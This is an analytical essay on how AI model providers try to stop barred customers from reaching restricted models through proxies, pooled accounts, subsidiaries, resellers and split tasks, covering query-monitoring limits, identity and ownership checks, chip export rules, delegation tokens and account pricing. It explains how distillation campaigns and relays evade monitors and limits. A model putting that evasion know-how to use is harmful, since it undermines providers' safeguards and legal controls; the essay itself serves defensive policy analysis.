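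Real attackers do leave links between their accounts, often obvious ones. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), the largest campaign Anthropic has reported ran more than 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts in three months. Anthropic could connect the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the paper's simulations, attackers without customers of their own struggled to find enough prompts that were both useful and typical of ordinary users.

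The study also proves a limit much like the one in the two-worlds argument. If the traffic from a relay's account is statistically the same as that of the users it serves, no monitor that sees only the queries can tell the relay from those users. The study describes this similarity as an assumption, because a relay that mixes many people's sessions in one account may look less coherent than a single user.

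These large campaigns are limited evidence against Sun and colleagues, because distillation needs a huge number of answers and repetition is hard to avoid at that scale. Someone who needs four pieces of code has far fewer chances to make a mistake. The known campaigns are also the ones that somebody managed to link, so they can't show how many others left no traces that could be linked.

### Evidence that escapes the result

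The proof covers everything a provider can compute from requests and linkable groups. It does not apply if the provider gets evidence from another source or changes what attackers can do with the answers.

The most direct addition is evidence about who stands behind an account, such as a verified identity or a payment record. The provider doesn't always need to know the customer's name. In *Clear Human Web* (2026), a trusted issuer gives each person a limited number of tokens for each website and period, and the tokens contain no personal data. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) credits Friedman and Resnick with a related idea, free pseudonyms that users cannot replace. Users with such pseudonyms cannot escape a bad record, and honest newcomers can avoid permanent suspicion.

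A provider can also make each new identity or attempt expensive. The cost must apply to every identity, because an attacker can spread a shared cost over many accounts. Maleki and colleagues show that limiting the number of accounts per phone number removes that saving without raising the price for someone who needs only one account.

A provider can also look for evidence of pooling in what happens to its answers. If customers have to run generated code in the provider's test environment, the provider may see them combine pieces that were requested separately. The provider could also require customers to name the recipient of each answer, then check the name independently. An output filter that reads only the draft answer adds no evidence about pooling, though it can make the answer less useful to an attacker.

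Finally, a provider can give users less to combine by limiting an approval to one project, restricting the tools a model may use, or releasing results only in a finished form, as Anthropic's code-scanning service does.

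## Checking who stands behind a request

A provider can check passports, share registers and payment records for evidence that isn't in the requests themselves. Each proves less than the provider would like, and honest customers bear most of the burden of collecting this evidence.

### Documents

A passport check with a live selfie proves that somebody holding a document sat in front of a camera that day. It makes it harder to open accounts in bulk and gives the provider a name to compare with other accounts. It can't show who types the questions a week later, or who the answers are for.

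Company documents have the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes US prosecutions over AI chips smuggled to China. In one, the defendants allegedly ordered chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. In another, the defendants allegedly used ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after the United States began requiring licences for the chips involved. A check of the company register would have confirmed that both companies existed, but not who the chips were for.

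The payments were more revealing, because ALX allegedly received about $1 million from a company in China that wasn't among the listed recipients of the chips. An AI provider could look for the same mismatch between the customer and whoever pays the bill, although universities, parent companies and family members often pay for other people's accounts.

Anthropic's vetting programme for cyber work asks firms without an industry accreditation to show that they have been registered for at least a year. Prosecutors say ALX shipped chips for nearly three years, and a similar rule would have delayed it for one of them. The rule also delays honest start-ups by a year.

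Document checks also exclude people based on which document they hold. According to UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), when Anthropic blocked many Russian accounts in October 2026, users had to verify their identity with a passport to regain access, and a Russian passport didn't help. If the check treats every Russian passport this way, it also shuts out Russians who have emigrated, even though a restriction on use in Russia is no reason to refuse them.

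### Who owns the customer

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 is meant for companies whose documents are in order. Under this rule, Anthropic refuses a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary if owners from excluded countries hold a majority stake, even if the subsidiary has a real local address and real local directors.

Other providers accept some of these customers. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because export law restrictions on AI services to a parent company don't extend to its subsidiaries. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in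 places where it can enforce its protections. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation.

If a provider accepts a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary can use the model for its own business without making a proxy request. It becomes an intermediary when it passes the answers to a parent that the provider would refuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does this, so an ownership test excludes the subsidiary either way. Anthropic's rule therefore excludes some companies that would never have passed anything on.

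The US government has a similar test for exports, known as the affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it in September 2025. Before then, a restriction on a named company didn't automatically apply to its subsidiaries. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule covers any foreign company in which restricted parties hold 50 per cent or more. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough.

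The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Oddly, this means it can cover a firm in which a restricted company has a small indirect share but not one in which it has a larger share. If a restricted company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, the rule covers B and therefore C, even though the restricted company's share of C is only 25 per cent. If the restricted company instead owns 49 per cent of B, and B owns all of C, the rule covers neither firm, even though the restricted company's share of C is 49 per cent.

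The rule also does not cover firms that a restricted company controls with less than half the shares, for example by choosing most of the board. It exempts US companies, whoever owns them. It is slightly stricter than a majority test such as Anthropic's, because it covers a joint venture split equally between a restricted company and another owner.

An exporter may know that a restricted party owns part of a customer but not how much. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) says the exporter must then find out or apply for a licence. Finding out can take a long time where share registers aren't public.

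The rule is suspended for now. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) first suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a deal in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The firm adds that BIS hasn't repealed the rule and that the duty to investigate an unknown ownership share still applies.

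The timing of this control has depended on a deal over minerals. Its return wouldn't settle much for AI models, because it is doubtful whether an answer from a hosted model counts as an export.

### Bans on resale and sharing

A clause that forbids customers to resell or lend an account gives the provider grounds to close the account if it discovers a breach some other way. The clause probably also deters people who hadn't realised that lending a login was a problem. But it doesn't show who is using the account, and Clearview's ban on sharing didn't stop the Leander officer who ran searches for Austin.

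A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. UA.News reports that requests from Russia sometimes pass through three or four intermediaries. The provider has an agreement only with the nearest one, who may have used a false name. The Atlantic Council recommends extending disclosure duties along the whole chain, so that each reseller and business customer would have to reveal its owners. This should work on resellers that want to trade openly, but sellers that already hide from the provider would presumably ignore it.

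Sometimes the principal seeks access publicly. Russian procurement notices from 2026 include a request by the National Payment Card System for Claude subscriptions and one by the retail chain Magnit for licences to Anthropic's coding product. A notice shows only that an organisation wanted access, not that it got any. But it names the principal, which account records seldom do, and an investigator can read it without opening anyone's messages.

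Strict bans on sharing accounts mostly inconvenience small users, such as a charity with one login for four volunteers. A provider can avoid much of this by selling cheap additional seats, which also tells it each user's name.

### The customer's customer

US rules on AI chips have gone further than most in requiring sellers to check who is behind a customer. A company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing a chip, so the name on the delivery note may not show who uses the hardware.

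In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The company receiving the chips must screen its own customers and keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely.

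BIS expected the change to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That is barely enough time to trace one customer's parent company, so the estimate must leave out most of the checking. Verifying the answers is harder still. Tang and Tran (2026) warn in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that shell companies in China can hide who benefits, and that buyers can redirect chips after importing them.

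A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to, or for, a company based in China or another listed country. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

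The word "for" covers proxy requests. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads it to include a data centre whose customer comes from an unlisted country but trains AI models for a Chinese company. The exporter is supposed to consider the principal, even when an eligible intermediary rents the chips.

Exporters must also get information on how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, the exporter is presumed to have known about the forbidden use, so exporters gain nothing by not asking. The presumption doesn't help when a data centre lies convincingly, and a small data centre with honest customers but poor records may be unable to buy chips.

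The rule deals with one kind of splitting by adding together data centres that operate as a single pool, but it doesn't combine unconnected ones. A company that rented 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 chips without passing the threshold at any of them, though ten separate pools would be much less useful for training one large model.

Tang and Tran anticipated this in February. Members of their working group thought that if a sensitive job could run on ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. Here that would mean about 75 chips, which could bring in university laboratories and start-ups. Cloud companies would also have to compare payments, identities and hours of use to find customers who were working together. Other members replied that any sensible threshold would still apply mainly to very expensive clusters and would not affect routine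 research.

It is too early to judge the results, since data centres that already serve the affected companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, that would explicitly extend export controls to remote use of computing power.

### Two names on one request

Suppose Maria, a tester at an approved firm, tells an AI agent to examine a server. The model provider sees only Maria if the agent uses her login, and only the agent if it uses its own.

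*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides a way to record both who is making a request and whom they are making it for. It uses tokens, digital passes that show who someone is and what they may do.

1. Maria logs in and receives a token.
2. The agent has a token of its own.
3. The agent sends both to an authorisation server, marking Maria's as the subject and its own as the actor.
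4. The server checks whether the agent may act for Maria. If so, it issues a new token with her name in the subject field and the agent's in the actor field.
5. The model provider reads the new token, and can log both names or refuse the request because of either.

If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the actor field in the next token names the second agent and nests the first inside it as an earlier actor. Under the standard, access decisions should depend only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are included for information. That rule is reasonable for a calendar or a photo album, but the provider of a restricted model would need a stricter rule of its own, because the party it would refuse may be in the middle of the chain.

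*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same family of standards. It adds a credential that describes the agent and a delegation token that states what the user has allowed the agent to do. A provider could then see that Maria had authorised a scan of one server, and stop the agent when it asked for help scanning another.

Suppose Maria is working for a client that Anthropic would refuse, and she doesn't mention the client. Every signature in the record is valid, since Maria did log in and the agent did act for her. The client doesn't appear because it never logged in. The subject field identifies whoever started the chain of tokens, who may not be the principal. A relay would produce an equally valid record, with the name on the pooled account as the subject.

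Anthropic could require clients to log in and delegate their work to Maria. Eligible clients would do so, and the record would show the client, Maria and the agent. The barred client would not log in, and Maria would say that the work was her own. Delegation records are good at fixing honest omissions, such as a secretary forgetting to name her boss. They wouldn't expose Maria's lie, but because she had to tell it, her intent would be much easier to prove if the client were discovered later.

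### What a fresh identity costs

If a provider can't find out who is behind an account, it can still make accounts expensive. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 667 exchanges per account across 24,000 accounts. The table compares these campaigns with two others and with a single task split six ways. The account prices of $2 and $50 are illustrative.

| Activity | Accounts | Requests per account | Bill at $2 each | Bill at $50 each | Account cost per request at $50 |
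|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The February campaigns | 24,000 | 667 | $48,000 | $1.2 million | 7.5 cents |
| Alibaba's alleged campaign | 25,000 | 1,160 | $50,000 | $1.25 million | 4.3 cents |
| The largest campaign Anthropic has reported | 3,500 | 43,000 | $7,000 | $175,000 | 0.1 cents |
| One task split six ways | 6 | 1 | $12 | $300 | $50 |

The Alibaba figures come from a letter Anthropic sent to a Senate committee, as reported by the Atlantic Council. The figures for the largest campaign are minimums.

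Charging more for accounts raises costs for a campaign that needs many of them, but the effect depends largely on how long each account lasts. The largest campaign sent so many requests through each account that a $50 fee per account would have added about a tenth of a cent per request. Closing accounts after 667 requests would raise that to 7.5 cents, about 65 times as much. A provider that raises the price without also detecting abuse sooner may achieve very little.

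Neither change does much to stop a split task. Six accounts at $50 each cost $300, which anyone determined enough to plan six separate requests for a forbidden tool can afford. At the same price per account, the February campaigns would cost $1.2 million. Six accounts would cost that much only at $200,000 each.

Honest customers pay the higher price too. If a million of them opened accounts, they would pay an extra $48 each, or $48 million in total. The February campaigns would have paid about $1.15 million more, so honest customers would pay roughly $42 for every $1 from the distillers. A deposit that the provider refunds after a year without problems would be fairer. However, a student may not have $50 to spare for that long, and an attacker whom the provider never catches would also get the deposit back.

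An attacker can't quickly get vetted access with money alone. Under Anthropic's rules for firms without an accreditation, an attacker using six firms would need each one to have a registration at least a year old, a record of real work and two certified testers. If the firms listed the same testers, Anthropic could link them by comparing certificates. The attacker would do better to find someone who already has access.

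### A contractor and Mythos Preview

According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for a contractor.

The Next Web reports that the group collects information about unreleased models. The group had reportedly been using Mythos regularly, and it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

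Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the group had gained access, though a live demonstration is fairly good evidence that it had. It is also unclear how the group used the contractor's position. If the contractor's employee typed in the group's questions, those were proxy requests, but if the others logged in themselves, the case was closer to a shared or stolen account.

Either way, vetting Anthropic's chosen partner companies wouldn't have prevented it, because the reported route ran through a supplier. Vetting needs to cover staff at every organization with access to the model, including people who maintain or test it for the provider. Limiting Red Team Access to 75 people reduces how many could lend their access to others, but doesn't stop any of them from doing so.

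The group also seems to have exposed itself by showing a reporter what it could do. A more discreet group might have stayed hidden for longer, so one reported incident in the scheme's first month is very weak evidence of how often vetted access leaks.

### Where refused customers go

Stricter checks may send people to an intermediary instead of stopping them. Russia offers a recent example. According to UA.News, the number of unofficial sellers of foreign AI services there grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. The complaints about passport checks came in October, so the checks can't explain that growth, but demand reportedly surged in the autumn, partly because of the blocked accounts.

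One Russian company that sells access to AI models estimates that the unofficial sellers take in 100 to 150 million roubles a month, compared with about 700 million for sellers that operate legally in Russia. It expects the unofficial trade to double by the end of the year. The company competes with these sellers, which is a reason to treat its figures with caution.

Unofficial sellers probably attract Russian customers partly on price, since they sometimes charge 70 per cent less than the official rate and those customers already had legal sellers to choose from. The legal sellers typically get access through their own companies abroad, so an American provider that bars Russian customers may consider their requests proxy requests too.

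Some sellers may give displaced customers a cheaper Chinese model instead of Claude, and Anthropic reported in September that such operators were selling customers' conversations. A provider might count the substitution as a success, since a barred company ends up with a weaker model instead of the restricted one. Selling conversations also harms people who only wanted help with ordinary tasks such as homework.

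Spyware companies have moved in response to controls for years. The Atlantic Council describes how QuaDream, an Israeli company, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The think tank wants governments to track founders and senior staff as well as company names, because the same people tend to reappear at new firms. Tracking people would help identify a new company with old owners, but it could also follow an employee who left a restricted company for good reasons, unless the records show who ran the company and who only worked there.

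Tang and Tran expect something similar with computing power. If renting chips becomes harder, some customers may try to buy smuggled ones or rent from companies outside US control. If China can import more chips legally, it may rent fewer. A fall in one kind of access therefore doesn't show that total access has fallen. To measure the effect of a check, a provider or regulator would need to estimate use through the other routes before and after the check began.

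### Warnings between providers

A customer banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day, so providers may want to compare evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, and in the same month OpenAI suspended customers linked to Alibaba on the same suspicion. The timing doesn't establish that the two companies had compared evidence.

AI providers have different rules, so a "banned customer" warning from one is of little use to another without the reason. Anthropic refuses companies that are majority-owned from China, for example, while OpenAI may accept such a company in Singapore. Sharing the underlying fact, such as that one payment card funded forty closed accounts, would be more helpful because each provider could then apply its own rules.

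Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. Suppose four providers each wrongly flag one honest customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. If they don't share flags, a customer banned by mistake at one provider can still use the other three. If they all block anyone flagged by any of the four, about four honest customers in 1,000 lose access everywhere. A provider that receives another company's flag should review the customer before deciding whether to block them. The flag should have an expiry date, and the customer should have a way to reply.

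Competition law adds another difficulty. An agreement between companies on whom to refuse can look like a boycott, and here some of the customers they want to refuse are rival AI developers. In a 2014 joint policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they had in mind technical details such as malware signatures.

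A relay's internet address is close to a purely technical fact. A customer's name, spending and pattern of use are much closer to commercial secrets, and they are also the details privacy law is most likely to protect. Providers would be safer exchanging narrow technical facts and deciding separately what to do. An independent body could hold the more sensitive records and tell two companies only that their cases matched.

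### Proving one fact at a time

Some of the loss of privacy is avoidable. The Commerce order of June 2026 required Anthropic to know whether each user was a US citizen or permanent resident, and a passport reveals much more. With a privacy-preserving credential, a bank or government office would check the passport once and sign a digital statement. The user's phone could then prove to Anthropic that the statement listed the user as a citizen or permanent resident, without revealing a name or date of birth. A company could similarly prove that no excluded owner held a majority stake without publishing its list of shareholders.

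A credential like this limits the number of accounts only if it also produces a code that stays the same whenever its owner uses it with one provider. The provider can then link ten accounts that share a code without knowing whose they are. For ordinary accounts, each provider should receive a different code, as in the Chinese design for agent identities. Applicants for the most dangerous tools could agree to use one code with every provider. That would reveal when someone had split a task between companies, and only those applicants would lose some privacy.

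The holder can still lend the phone, or ask a question for a friend. The system also depends on the offices that issue credentials, because one dishonest office could issue them for any number of fake people. People without a passport, or from a country with no trusted issuer, need another way to apply. If the provider offers a manual review, it has to be about as hard to cheat as the credential check, or attackers will use it too.
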